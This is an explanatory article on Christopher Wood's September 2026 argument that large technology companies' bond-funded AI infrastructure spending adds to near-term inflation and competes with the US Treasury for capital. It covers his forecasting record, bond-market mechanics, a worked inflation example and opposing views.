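# Christopher Wood's September 2026 warning that bond-funded AI spending adds to inflation

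## Christopher Wood, bond markets and inflation in 2026

In early September 2026 Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told clients that the largest US technology companies had raised $223 billion in bonds that year, mostly to build infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI). He said this spending was inflationary in the near term and that the companies now competed with the US government for long-term capital. He preferred gold and gold-mining shares to long-term government bonds.

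Wood made the argument in GREED & fear, his weekly newsletter for Jefferies' clients. It reached a wider public on 4 September through Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants' AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge* (2026) and a slightly fuller account on the website of an Indian broker, 5paisa's *AI Boom Fuels Borrowing Surge* (2026). His claims about prices and capital and his advice on gold could each be right or wrong independently. For instance, gold could rise because of a war even if AI spending had no effect on consumer prices.

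### Wood's career and record

Wood is Jefferies' global head of equity strategy, based in Hong Kong. According to Money Maze Podcast's *Greed & Fear!*, he worked for The Economist from 1984 to 1994, including as bureau chief in New York and Tokyo, and has ranked first among equity strategists in Asiamoney magazine's polls 18 times since 1996. He started GREED & fear in 1996 and wrote it for many years at CLSA, a Hong Kong brokerage, before moving to Jefferies.

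Wood is known for warning about bubbles. ByteTree's *Bitcoin and Gold in 2026 with Chris Wood* (2026) lists Japan's credit bubble in the late 1980s, the Asian crisis, the dotcom bust and the credit crisis of 2008, but it also calls him "a market god", so it is not a neutral source. The dotcom call is the best documented. Investment Executive's *Greed & Fear analyst wins out*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal profile from the early 2000s, reports that readers of Wood's March 2000 report "A Passion Spent" sold their Nasdaq shares practically at the peak. According to the same profile, he was worried about Thailand's finances before the 1997 devaluation. The Japanese call is harder to check. Stokes (2008), in *The Best of the East*, wrote that Wood's book on the bubble had appeared sixteen years earlier, in 1992. Tokyo's market had already crashed by then, so the book explains the collapse,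 and any forecast of it would have to be in older journalism.

Admirers' lists of Wood's forecasts leave out the ones that proved wrong. In the same Journal profile, Wood said that the fall of technology stocks and of Enron had set off an American version of the Asian crisis, "so much bigger than anything that ever happened in Asia". A crisis on that scale came in 2008, but through mortgages, so the forecast can be called either wrong or six years early. In 2008 Wood expected Asian shares to rally briefly and then slump again in 2009, according to Morrow's *CLSA sees short-term gain, long-term pain for Asia stocks*. They ended 2009 far higher than they began it. Off Piste Investing's *Chris Wood of Jefferies (MPP)*, a blogger's notes on a February 2023 interview, gives his base case as a US recession later that year, which did not happen. Others also misjudged 2023. Financial Advisor's *Everything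 Wall Street Got Wrong in 2023* quotes Morgan Stanley's strategist admitting "we were wrong" about US shares.

Whether Wood's forecasts look right can depend heavily on when they are checked, as his gold forecast shows. In June 2009 he forecast a price of $3,500 an ounce "in the coming years", according to the Dutch trade publication Investment Officer's *Goudprijs naar 3500 troy ounce* (2009). An ounce cost $1,622 in September 2022 but touched $5,595 in January 2026. Both prices come from *Global Investment Strategy and Gold*, Wood's April slides for clients (Wood, 2026).

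A handful of famous calls from some 1,500 weekly letters can't show how often Wood has been right. The model portfolios in those slides are a fairer test because Jefferies tracks them continuously, though they are hypothetical and Jefferies calculates the returns itself. The Asian share portfolio had returned 17.3% a year since September 2002, against 10.6% for its benchmark. A portfolio of government bonds from China, India, Singapore and Brazil had gained 39.1% in dollars since March 2020, while an index of bonds from the G7 group of rich countries had lost 16.6%.

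The slides also contain a portfolio for dollar-based pension funds, with 45% in gold bullion, 25% in gold-mining shares, 30% in Asian shares and no Treasuries (bonds issued by the US federal government). Wood has given gold and gold miners large weights in it since 2002, when gold cost $323 an ounce. He thus favored gold two decades before the AI borrowing boom, and in the September note he added a new reason to hold it.

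Wood was sceptical of the AI boom before he wrote about its effect on prices. Austin (2025), in *Jefferies’ Chris Wood called Japan’s crash and the U.S. housing bubble*, reported a November 2025 speech in which Wood described an "AI capex arms race". (Capex, or capital expenditure, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips.) Wood argued that the profits so far had gone to suppliers such as the chipmaker Nvidia, whose shares he had recently sold, and that it was "completely unclear" who would earn a return on the rest. He thought overinvestment would almost inevitably lead to a bust, but could not say when. A bust would tend to lower prices and interest rates, so it matters that his September warning was about the "near term".

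A broker's strategist is paid to give fund managers ideas they can trade on. Those clients vote in the polls, and they value a vivid, early and arguable view more than a cautious average of everyone else's. But Wood told the Journal that "trying to be different on everything will get you blown up." His April slides include the usual certification that no part of his pay depends on the specific views he expresses. They also disclose that analysts' pay depends partly on the firm's overall results, including investment banking income, and that Jefferies seeks business from companies it covers. That conflict would ordinarily encourage optimism about big borrowers, which Wood has not shown.

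### Prices, yields and spreads

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. If a ten-year Treasury pays $50 a year and returns $1,000 at the end, a buyer who pays $1,000 for it earns a yield, or annual return, of 5%. A company's ten-year bond with the same payments might sell for only $926, because investors see some risk that the company will not pay. At that price, it yields 6%. The gap between the two yields, here one percentage point or 100 basis points, is the credit spread.

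A company's borrowing cost is the Treasury yield plus its own spread, and the two can move separately. Free Press Journal reported that spreads on Amazon, Alphabet and Meta bonds had widened in recent months, which means lenders wanted a larger premium over Treasury yields to lend to those companies. Wider spreads do not show whether Treasury yields also rose.

If Treasury yields themselves rose from 5% to 6%, the Treasury in the example would also fall to $926, a loss of a little over 7%. A thirty-year Treasury with the same annual payment would fall to $862, a loss of almost 14%. Duration is the measure of this sensitivity, roughly the percentage loss for a rise of one percentage point in yields; at a 5% yield it is about 7.7 for the ten-year bond and 15.4 for the thirty-year. So $10 billion of new thirty-year bonds loads investors with about as much interest-rate risk as $20 billion of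 ten-year bonds. Analysts call that load duration supply, and it is why the maturity of the technology companies' bonds matters as well as the total. In Goldman Sachs' *How AI Debt Is Reshaping the Credit Market* (2026), the bank's Zach Ablon said that AI companies and others funding AI had sold 40% of the year's investment-grade bonds with maturities of 15 years or more. (Investment grade is the rating agencies' label for borrowers unlikely to default.)

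Investors usually want compensation for that risk. Suppose they expect short-term interest rates to average 4% over the next thirty years, and a thirty-year Treasury yields 5.25%. The extra 1.25 points are the term premium. Nobody can observe what investors expect over thirty years, so economists estimate the premium with models. Vontobel's *Investors' Outlook* (2026) explains that the premium can grow when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, does less to hold long-term yields down, because private investors must then absorb more duration and want a higher premium for it. Long-dated company bonds add to the duration that many of the same investors must absorb.

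Crowding out occurs when one borrower's demand for funds raises borrowing costs for others. In the textbook case, the government borrows heavily, interest rates rise and private companies shelve their projects. In 2026 commentators spoke of "reverse crowding out", in which companies' borrowing raises the government's costs, and this is essentially Wood's claim about capital. A rise in Treasury yields cannot prove that claim. Yields also rise when investors expect more inflation or, as UBS's *Navigating higher long-end yields* points out, when growth is gaining momentum, which productivity gains from AI could cause.

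### Dearer goods and inflation

Wood's claim about prices depends on the distinction between a relative price rise and inflation. If electricity makes up 2.5% of household spending and its price rises by 10%, the cost of the whole basket rises by 0.25%. If electricity then stays at its new price, it adds nothing to inflation in the following year. This is a relative price rise, in which one good becomes more expensive compared with others. Inflation is a rise in the general price level, which covers most goods and services and usually wages as well.

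Higher energy prices accounted for nearly all of the jump in inflation in March 2026. Energy prices were 12.5% higher than a year earlier, and Wood's slides show the annual rise in the consumer price index (CPI) going from 2.4% in February to 3.3% in March. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, rose only from 2.5% to 2.6%.

According to 5paisa, Wood called the AI build-out inflationary because of the real resources going into it, namely data centres, specialised chips and electricity. Heavy demand should raise the prices of these resources, but the general price level won't necessarily follow, and companies, not households, buy most of the chips. A relative price rise can grow into inflation if businesses pass on their higher costs, workers win matching raises and the central bank allows it. It can also fade, since households that pay more for power have less to spend on everything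 else.

### Why companies with so much cash began to borrow

The borrowers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies: usually Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though some counts drop Oracle. Until the middle of 2025 they paid for their investment mainly out of their own cash, with some private finance. Aberdeen Investments' *AI fever hits bond markets* places the change in the second half of that year. In July there was little talk of AI in the public bond markets; then came a rush of bond sales within three months, $30 billion of it from Meta. The five companies had sold an average of $28 billion of US corporate bonds a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Bank of America figures in scenarica's *The Crossover* (2026). In 2025 they sold $121 billion. (Goldman Sachs has the hyperscalers' 2025 total at $108 billion worldwide, a reminder that these counts do not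 line up exactly.)

Investment was using a growing share of the companies' cash. Wood's slides compare the capex of four companies, excluding Oracle, with their operating cash flow, which is the money a business brings in before it invests. Capex took 41% of that cash in 2023 and 65% in 2025, and was forecast to take 84% in 2026. Capex of $376 billion in 2025 left the four with roughly $200 billion, and the forecast of $620 billion for 2026 would leave about $120 billion, from which they also pay dividends and buy back shares. Spending plans kept growing, and by July Aviva Investors' *Bond Voyage* (2026) put guidance for all five companies at about $800 billion for 2026, double the year before.

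Even at 84%, the companies could on paper have covered their capex without borrowing. Amanda Lynam, Goldman Sachs' head of credit strategy research, said they borrowed anyway because they were raising money early for an investment cycle that will last years, and because new investments take between three months and two years to start earning. She added that they had very high credit ratings and little debt, so borrowing was cheap. Her team estimated that they could add about $2 trillion of debt and remain investment grade. Much of their future spending was already under contract. The rating agency Moody's found $969 billion of commitments at the five companies, including $662 billion for data-centre leases that had yet to start (Fortune, 2026). Alphabet said it had $100 billion of debt outstanding in six major currencies, according to Kitco's *Banks get creative and look further afield as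 AI-fueled debt soars* (2026).

In the speech that Austin reported, Wood attributed the bond-funded spending to fear, saying, "They're terrified of being disrupted." Fear explains the spending better than it explains the use of bonds, and is broadly consistent with Lynam's reasons.

Bonds still finance less than half of the hyperscalers' capital spending. Goldman Sachs estimated that debt covered 27% of it in 2025 and would cover about a third in 2026, peaking at 35% in 2027. Most of the demand for chips and power that Wood called inflationary would have existed even if the companies had sold no bonds.

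### The economy at the start of September 2026

When Wood published his note, the US economy already had other reasons for high inflation and high bond yields. The war with Iran had driven Brent crude, the international oil benchmark, from $72.5 a barrel at the end of February to $119.2 in late March. The price eased to about $95 in April, but renewed tension pushed it up again over the summer. Consumer price inflation had reached 3.3% in March, its highest since May 2024, and in early September Vontobel still described it as above target (the Federal Reserve aims for 2%). The Fed left its policy rate unchanged in July, though three policymakers voted for an immediate rise of 25 basis points. In April the three-month Treasury bill, whose yield stays close to the policy rate, had paid about 3.7%. On 21 August the thirty-year Treasury yield closed above 5.27%, near its 2007 peak of 5.41%, even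 though the Treasury had just doubled its planned buybacks of long-dated bonds. Federal debt had passed $40 trillion. Oil and government deficits were already pushing up the prices and yields that Wood tied to AI, so neither the inflation rate nor the thirty-year yield alone is enough to measure how much AI borrowing added.

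## What Wood's note of September 2026 said

Wood's note went only to clients, and the public knows it through the summaries by 5paisa and Free Press Journal, which give the same figures in nearly the same order. Both probably drew on one text, either the note itself or an agency report about it, so they shouldn't count as two independent sources. Neither quotes Wood directly, so even the word "inflationary" may be a journalist's. His claim about capital is better supported, because Long (2026), in *Jefferies警告“2008时刻”*, a Chinese report on Wood's next quarterly, quotes him as writing that the hyperscalers' demand for long-term funding competes with the federal government's.

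The most likely date for the September note is Thursday the 3rd. Neither outlet dated it, but both wrote on 4 September that Alphabet had raised $29 billion "last month", meaning August, which suggests the note came out in the first four days of September. Wood seems to publish on Thursdays. He wrote *The Appetite For Memory* (Wood, 2026) on Thursday 22 January, and Indian press reports on his other issues tend to appear on a Friday or Saturday.

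### From bond sales to inflation

Wood's argument about prices starts with the hyperscalers' borrowing. They had raised $223 billion in bonds by early September, against $108 billion in all of 2025. These figures probably came from Goldman Sachs or the same data. Goldman Sachs had the same total for 2025 and $194 billion for 2026 so far, and Wood used that second figure in July, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *AI Investment Boom Faces Rising Credit Risks* (2026). Adding Alphabet's $29 billion gives exactly $223 billion. If Wood updated the total that way, he counted no new sales by the other companies. His October figures cover five hyperscalers and the September count probably does too, though Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months* gives nearly the same totals for Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone.

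The money goes into data centres, chips and electricity, which tie up labour, materials, machines and power that others could have used. Selling a bond only moves money from an investor to Alphabet. Prices come under pressure when Alphabet hires electricians and orders transformers that a factory or a hospital also wants. AI may later make the economy more productive and lower costs, but Wood called the present phase inflationary because the build-out uses up resources now.

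Cash still pays for most of the AI build-out, so total capex is a better guide to the pressure on resources than borrowing is. Free Press Journal's report makes the bonds look like the cause by opening with the surge in borrowing and the inflation worries it had raised. In July Wood put capex for the four largest companies at $695 billion in 2026 and $870 billion in 2027. In January he had cited a consensus forecast of only $480 billion for 2026. Suppliers who had planned for the January figure therefore faced orders about 45% larger, which makes shortages plausible, though part of the increase may reflect higher chip prices rather than more chips.

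Wood expected the effect on prices to reverse eventually. If AI raises productivity substantially, companies may need fewer workers, which would hold wages down. 5paisa adds that the share of US output paid to workers had already fallen to a record low. This is weak evidence about AI, because the share had been falling on and off since about 2000.

Neither summary gives the amount of inflation the spending causes, the price index it should show up in, or the length of the "near term". 5paisa describes the borrowing as another layer on top of existing inflationary pressures, so Wood evidently didn't think AI was the only cause. Investors would have little reason to sell thirty-year Treasuries if AI spending added a tenth of a percentage point to consumer price inflation, but much more reason if it added a full point.

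### Growth that depends on AI spending

Wood estimated that AI-related capital spending accounted for about 48% of the increase in real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) over the four quarters to mid-2026. That share depends heavily on how one treats imported chips. He inferred that a slowdown in AI spending would leave the economy vulnerable.

An economy that gets half its growth from rising AI investment would slow sharply if that investment merely levelled off. Suppose companies spend $100 billion on data centres in one year and $150 billion in each of the next two. The spending adds $50 billion to growth in the second year and nothing in the third, although the companies are still spending at a record rate.

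Wood saw little sign of this in September. In July, Alphabet had raised its planned capex for 2026 by $15 billion, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. By the end of March, customers had signed contracts for about $2.1 trillion of future services from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle, 184% more than a year earlier. In July, though, Wood had pointed out that such contracts show demand but also carry credit risk, since the companies are building data centres for customers who may be unable to pay.

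AI investment can account for a large share of growth without the economy overheating. According to Wood's own figures from January, real AI-related investment in the third quarter of 2025 was 15.3% higher than a year earlier, while all other business investment (excluding housing) was 2.8% lower. The figures fit two explanations for that fall. Other companies may have been building less for reasons of their own, which would have left electricians and materials free for data centres, so the AI boom would have pushed prices up less than its size suggests. Or they may have cut back because AI companies had made labour, equipment or loans too expensive, in which case the fall is a symptom of the scarcity that Wood described.

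### Competition with the Treasury

Wood's claim about capital concerns investors who buy long-term bonds, such as pension funds and insurers, which have only so much to lend for twenty or thirty years. If Alphabet offers them bonds that yield more than Treasuries, some will buy fewer Treasuries, and the government then has to offer a higher yield to sell the rest. Wolf Street's *One Thing Is Clear about the AI Boom* (2026) describes this happening in early August, when investors placed $115 billion of orders for new Alphabet bonds. The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 6 basis points, to 4.67%, as news of the sale emerged. Yields often move that much in a day for other reasons, so the timing is weak evidence that the sale caused the rise.

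By September this argument was already familiar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had blamed AI companies' bond sales for a fall in bond prices in August, though he had an obvious reason to blame the companies and not the federal deficit. Patterson and Mallaby discussed whether his claim was right in a podcast of 26 August, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* Three days later, Ma (2026) reported on "reverse crowding out" in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*. Agreement among so many commentators in two weeks is weak evidence for the argument, because they were all reacting to the same rise in yields.

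Wood thought the Treasury was doing more than the Federal Reserve to keep yields from rising too far, and that the hyperscalers' borrowing made this harder. One of the Treasury's tools is the buyback, in which it buys its own older bonds from investors, leaving fewer for the market to hold. On 19 August it announced that between 9 September and 4 November it would buy at least $4 billion of longer-dated bonds per operation, up from $2 billion. Alphabet's borrowing in August alone was as large as seven of the enlarged operations. The comparison is rough because some of Alphabet's bonds may fall due much sooner than those the Treasury is buying, but it shows how small the buybacks are. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Treasury’s Buyback Surprise Says About the Bond Market* argued that such measures were unlikely to hold yields down for long without a change in policy or an economic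 slowdown.

The only bond-price evidence in the September summaries is that credit spreads widened at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. In October Wood put the increase at 13 to 16 basis points since early June. On $29 billion of new bonds, an extra 15 basis points costs about $44 million a year, a very small expense for Alphabet.

Wider spreads are also weaker evidence for Wood's claim than they seem. If investors just moved from Treasuries to Alphabet's bonds, Treasury yields would rise relative to Alphabet's and the spread would narrow. The spread widens when investors want more compensation for holding Alphabet's bonds in particular, because there are so many of them or because the company looks riskier. Free Press Journal attributed the widening to investors' assessment of higher debt levels. A large supply of company bonds could raise Treasury yields and raise company yields even more, so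 wider spreads don't contradict Wood. But neither summary reports how much of the rise in Treasury yields he attributed to the hyperscalers.

### From bond yields to gold

Wood's case for gold over long-term Treasuries depends on the dollar. According to Free Press Journal, he thought the pressure on bond markets strengthened the case for assets that protect against a weak currency. It isn't obvious why higher yields should weaken the dollar, since they normally attract foreign money into it. They also make gold less appealing because it pays no interest. Wood himself had warned in June that rising yields could push gold down in the near term, according to Business Today, an Indian magazine. He suggested buying more if the price fell to between $3,800 and $4,000 an ounce.

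In the same June note, Wood explained why he expected the dollar to weaken anyway. Net interest on federal debt had reached an annual rate of $1.03 trillion, or 19% of the government's receipts. Interest and entitlement programmes such as Social Security together took more than 93% of receipts. Wood did not believe politicians would accept the austerity needed to close the deficit. He expected financial repression instead, meaning policies that keep borrowing costs artificially low while inflation erodes the value of the debt. One such policy is yield-curve control, under which the central bank buys as many government bonds as it takes to keep yields below a ceiling. It creates the money for these purchases, so if investors lost confidence in US debt, the dollar would fall instead of yields rising.

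The advice therefore depends on more steps than the September summaries suggest. It assumes that the hyperscalers' borrowing raises Treasury yields, that higher yields make the government's interest bill harder to bear, that the authorities respond by capping yields, and that the dollar then falls against gold. The cap is the weakest of these assumptions. If the authorities let yields rise, holders of long-term Treasuries lose money, but gold may fall too. If Congress cut the deficit, Treasuries could do well. Wood's recommendation was relative, however, so it would still prove right if gold fell by less than Treasuries.

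Wood also argued in June that the world had already moved to a "de facto gold standard", because central banks now owned more gold than Treasuries. In January he had estimated that gold made up 29.8% of official reserves, up from 18.6% at the end of 2024. Nearly all of that change came from the price of gold, which rose from roughly $2,600 an ounce to $4,866 over the same period. Even if central banks had bought no gold and their other reserves had kept their value, gold's share would have grown to about 30%. Foreign investors' holdings of Treasuries are more relevant to Wood's case. They fell by $138.4 billion in March, the largest monthly drop since September 2022, though some of that may reflect lower bond prices rather than sales.

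### How the argument developed

A year earlier, Wood had treated AI spending and gold as largely separate subjects. In September 2025, he saw signs of mania in the stock market, according to Lokmat Times' *AI boom fuels market mania as Jefferies flags warning signs* (2025). Oracle's shares had jumped almost 40% in a day after it disclosed a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Nvidia had then pledged up to $100 billion to help OpenAI build data centres, to be filled with chips like Nvidia's. Wood compared this to the technology bubble of the early 2000s, when suppliers also financed their customers. He expected trouble to appear first at companies that rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave.

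His argument for gold in that note was about interest-rate policy, not AI. Stephen Miran, a new governor of the Federal Reserve, had spoken of a "third mandate" to moderate long-term interest rates, and Wood took this as a hint of yield-curve control. He then expected the Fed to hold yields down, but by September 2026 he thought the Treasury was doing more than the Fed to achieve this.

In the November 2025 speech about an "AI capex arms race", Wood was again mainly worried about what shareholders would earn. In January he compared AI to the airline industry, which has to spend heavily on equipment, rather than to a winner-takes-all business.

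The January note also contained an early version of his argument about scarce resources. AI companies were buying so many memory chips that contract prices had risen by about 50% in a quarter, and the Korean manufacturer Hynix had already sold its entire output for 2026. Makers of car electronics, telecoms equipment and consumer devices had to pay more. One of them was Nintendo, whose shares Wood held in a model portfolio. He wrote that the shortage was cutting into these companies' profit margins. To the extent that margins shrank, the companies were absorbing the cost rather than passing it on to consumers. The shortage showed that AI demand was raising a price for other industries, but it wasn't yet evidence of general inflation.

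In the summer Wood asked who would repay the debt. In late June he said the biggest risk to the technology rally was that investors would suddenly realise the hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic could not earn a return on their investment, according to ANI's *Jefferies Warns AI Malinvestment, Not Chip Supply, Could End Tech Rally* (2026). One reason was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model of comparable quality at a quarter of the cost. A month later IANS's *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026) reported his warning that such competition could cause "massive capital destruction" in the US stock market. His July notes also covered the move from cash to bonds, the wider spreads and the data-centre leases that do not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets.

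FT Alphaville discussed Wood's July argument in *This is nuts. When's the crash?* and wrote that scepticism about AI now felt like the consensus. It also suggested that brokers have a commercial reason to employ a few pessimists, because their warnings help to sell insurance against a crash. That is a fair caution about Wood's incentives, but it doesn't affect whether he was right about bonds.

In ANI's account of the July debt figures, Wood was concerned with returns on investment and the risk of default. By September he was using much the same borrowing figures to argue that AI spending also threatened people who owned no shares or bonds in technology companies. Holders of long-term Treasuries could lose through higher inflation, and through higher yields as the hyperscalers competed with the government for lenders.

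Wood could be right about both inflation and a crash if the inflation came first, but neither September summary gives dates. His advice on gold depended less on the order of events. In November he argued that gold could also gain if AI spending slowed, because markets would expect lower interest rates, according to EconoTimes' *Gold Could Gain if AI Spending Slows, Jefferies Strategist Says* (2026). A rise in the gold price would therefore be consistent with either an AI boom or a bust, and would not by itself confirm that AI spending was inflationary.

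## What economic theory says about borrowing, investment and prices

### How an investment boom can raise inflation

A data centre uses labour and materials as soon as building starts, but it may not open for two years, and its customers may take longer to become more productive with it. Prices barely move if the economy has idle workers and factories to take on the extra work. When the economy is near full capacity, the builder has to outbid other buyers for workers and materials. Suppliers then raise their prices, and electricians earn more and spend more, so some of the upward pressure on prices reaches businesses with no connection to AI.

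A central bank can prevent this by raising interest rates until households and other companies cut their spending enough to offset the extra investment. The neutral interest rate is the rate at which total demand matches what the economy can produce. An investment boom raises the neutral rate, because at the old rate people want to buy more than the economy can supply. A central bank that leaves its own rate unchanged during a boom is therefore in effect loosening policy. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) concludes that the Fed should, all else being equal, keep rates higher than it otherwise would.

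How long the neutral rate stays high depends on how AI affects growth. The New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu writes in Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that the neutral rate rises only during the transition if AI raises output once and growth then returns to normal, but stays higher permanently if AI permanently speeds up growth. The increase may also be smaller than the boom suggests, because in standard theory the neutral rate follows the growth of consumption. Technology makes up about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, the Minneapolis Fed economist Cristina Arellano told Horwich in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026).

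### A worked example

Suppose an economy is producing $30 trillion of goods and services a year, the most it can, with inflation at 2%. AI companies then raise their investment by $300 billion, or 1% of output. Suppose also that each 1% of excess demand adds 0.2 percentage points to inflation, and that each one-point rise in interest rates cuts other spending by 1% of output. The last two figures are illustrative, and economists disagree about the true values.

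If US suppliers provide everything and interest rates don't change, inflation rises to 2.2%. Keeping it at 2% requires raising interest rates by one percentage point, the same as the increase in the neutral rate. If half the money is spent on imported chips and servers, US suppliers receive only $150 billion of extra orders. Inflation then rises to 2.1% without a rate increase, and raising rates by half a point is enough to keep it at 2%.

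| Imports as a share of the new spending | Inflation if rates stay unchanged | Inflation if rates rise halfway to neutral | Inflation if rates rise all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20% | 2.10% (rates up 0.50 points) | 2.00% (rates up 1.00 point) |
| 50% | 2.10% | 2.05% (rates up 0.25 points) | 2.00% (rates up 0.50 points) |
| 80% | 2.04% | 2.02% (rates up 0.10 points) | 2.00% (rates up 0.20 points) |

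The 0.2 is the weakest assumption, because prices respond more sharply when suppliers run into a bottleneck. If the true figure were three times as large, the worst case would be 2.6% instead of 2.2%. The example also leaves out the extra spending by electricians and shareholders, which would add to demand.

Imports move some of the pressure abroad, but they don't remove it. In the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) found that suppliers such as Korea and Taiwan had been able to raise their export prices faster than their import costs rose. Countries that buy the equipment pay those higher prices, so an American who buys a laptop may pay more for its memory even if no US factory is short of workers.

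Inflation in this example depends on the level of AI spending, not its growth. If AI investment levels off, inflation stays at 2.2% until new capacity opens or the central bank acts. Inflation could keep rising if workers and companies come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly.

### Why higher yields work against inflation

Along each row of the table, inflation falls as interest rates rise. This is a problem for Wood, who warned of both inflation and upward pressure on long-term yields. If the hyperscalers' borrowing raises the thirty-year Treasury yield, mortgage rates rise with it. Fewer people then buy new houses, which frees some electricians to work on data centres. Taken alone, competition for capital is a reason to expect less inflation.

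Something like this may already have happened. According to Alisdair McKay, another Minneapolis Fed economist whom Horwich interviewed, total US private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018 because housing and, to a lesser extent, other construction have shrunk while data centres have grown. McKay said "you would think" such an opportunity would make a country invest more, "but we have not done that in the aggregate." The fall in housing freed resources, though the AI boom need not have caused it, since the Fed was already keeping rates high to fight inflation.

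By contrast, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues found that countries better prepared for AI had higher total investment, and inferred that AI had not displaced housing or public projects. But their index measures how ready a country was for AI in 2023, so countries with high scores may be ones that invest a lot anyway. The flat total for US investment is more relevant to a claim about US prices.

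Inflation and yields can still rise together when interest rates rise less than the neutral rate does, as in the middle column of the table. Wood's argument therefore also requires something to keep interest rates from rising as much as the neutral rate. The Treasury or the Fed could hold down long-term yields, or the Fed could react too slowly to the boom.

Jeff Currie, former head of commodities research at Goldman Sachs, stated this condition outright in a podcast interview on 7 September. Zhao's *商品大佬Jeff Currie*, a Chinese report on the interview, says Currie argued that financial repression keeps yields from rising as far as the debt would require, but eventually leads to inflation.

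Wood came close to saying the same when he predicted yield-curve control in June, and again in the remark 5paisa reported about the Treasury's efforts to contain yields. But both summaries of the September note attribute the inflation to the real resources going into AI, and neither connects it to official restraint on yields. The remark about the Treasury could also support the opposite conclusion, because if the companies' borrowing prevents the Treasury from holding yields down, higher yields will restrain spending. One can build a consistent argument from several of Wood's notes, but in that argument the authorities cause the inflation as much as the AI companies do.

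The Treasury's buybacks in August were probably too small to meet the condition. The thirty-year yield fell from above 5.3% to 5.19% on the announcement, but most of the fall had reversed two days later (Fortune, 2026). StoneX's *Bessent's buybacks* (2026) put the enlarged programme at about $144 billion a year, less than 0.5% of the $32 trillion Treasury market. Even if the buybacks had permanently lowered all interest rates by 0.1 points, they would have added only 0.02 points to inflation in the worked example. The World Gold Council's *You asked, we answered* (2026) said the buybacks were not yield-curve control but might be a step towards it.

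The Fed is a more plausible source of the missing condition. It held its policy rate in July with inflation above target, and in the spring the three-month Treasury bill yielded only about 0.4 percentage points more than inflation. If the AI boom had pushed the neutral rate well above that, policy was too loose. But nobody can observe the neutral rate, and long-term yields were also restraining borrowers. In Citi's *Markets Edition* (2026), a podcast of 9 September, the bank's analysts attributed most of the rise in those yields to real yields, which exclude expected inflation. Investors who expected policymakers to tolerate higher inflation would have pushed up the inflation part instead.

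### Whether it matters that companies sell bonds

An order for an electrical transformer adds the same demand whether the buyer pays with money from bonds or from past profits. Spending cash also adds to competition for capital, because companies usually keep some of their spare cash in Treasury bills, and the government loses a lender when a company spends that money.

Bonds matter most when they fund projects that would not otherwise happen. The hyperscalers could in theory have paid for their 2026 capex from cash, so some of their borrowing lets them maintain payments to shareholders, who spend part of the money. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips lack that cash and would build much less without lenders. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues estimate private credit (loans from investment funds) to AI-related companies at $200 billion in 2025, up from almost nothing in 2016.

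The effect of borrowing also depends on where the lender's money comes from. A pension fund that buys an Alphabet bond in place of another company's bond leaves that company with less to spend, so total demand may hardly change. When a bank lends, it creates a new deposit, so demand can rise without anyone else cutting back. Foreign savers can also add to the supply of funds. When an AI company buys chips from Taiwan, someone abroad ends up with the dollars. If they buy Treasuries with them, the government gets back some of the funding it lost to the AI companies.

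Funding investment with bonds also puts more pressure on long-term yields than funding it with cash. A company that spends cash mostly sells short-term bills, whereas one that issues a thirty-year bond adds to the supply of long-term debt, which can raise the term premium. If it does, mortgage rates rise even if the Fed leaves its policy rate unchanged. This justifies Wood's emphasis on bonds and supports his claim about capital, but it weakens his claim about prices.

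In principle, borrowing should also make the AI boom easier to restrain with higher interest rates, because companies that spend their own earnings are insulated from credit markets, as Lenzu noted in Liberty Street Economics. But even an extra percentage point of interest on all the bonds Wood counted would cost the hyperscalers only about 0.3% of their planned 2026 capex, so higher rates would mostly restrain home buyers and smaller companies.

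### The argument that AI lowers prices

The opposing view is that AI will let companies produce more with the same workers. If wages rise by 4% a year and output per worker by 1.5%, the labour cost of each unit rises by about 2.5%. If AI adds half a point to productivity growth, that cost rises by only 2%. Half a point is about the median of the estimates that Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues collected for AI's effect on growth in total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital together. If companies passed the whole saving on to customers and wage growth did not increase, the saving would outweigh the 0.2 points of extra inflation in the table's worst case.

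In *From AI productivity to disinflation*, Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im (2026) count Fed chair Kevin Warsh among those who think such a boom could allow lower interest rates. Mike Hunstad of the asset manager Northern Trust said AI could be one of the largest positive supply shocks in modern history, according to Euronews (2026).

However, AI's productivity gains may take time to appear. *AI Paradox* (2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, reports that studies of individual tasks and firms find gains of 15% to 60%, but that these had yet to appear in national statistics. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) reports that US total factor productivity had grown by 1.11% a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, slightly below its historical average of 1.23%. Over the four quarters of 2025, it grew by only 0.32%. Productivity may fall at first because companies have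 to retrain staff and reorganise before they benefit from the technology. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. McKay added that AI helps most with office work such as coding, which does little to make a data centre easier to build.

The evidence on how AI has affected inflation in the past is mixed. Horwich cites European research in which sectors that adopted more AI had lower inflation. Abo-Zaid (2026) found that US sectors with more exposure to AI tended to have higher inflation, and estimated that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to the national rate between 2007 and 2025. That estimate is a doubtful guide to 2026, because most of the period came before the data-centre boom. Abo-Zaid's index of AI intensity also includes patents and capital services, so it may pick up other things that changed as the economy became more digital.

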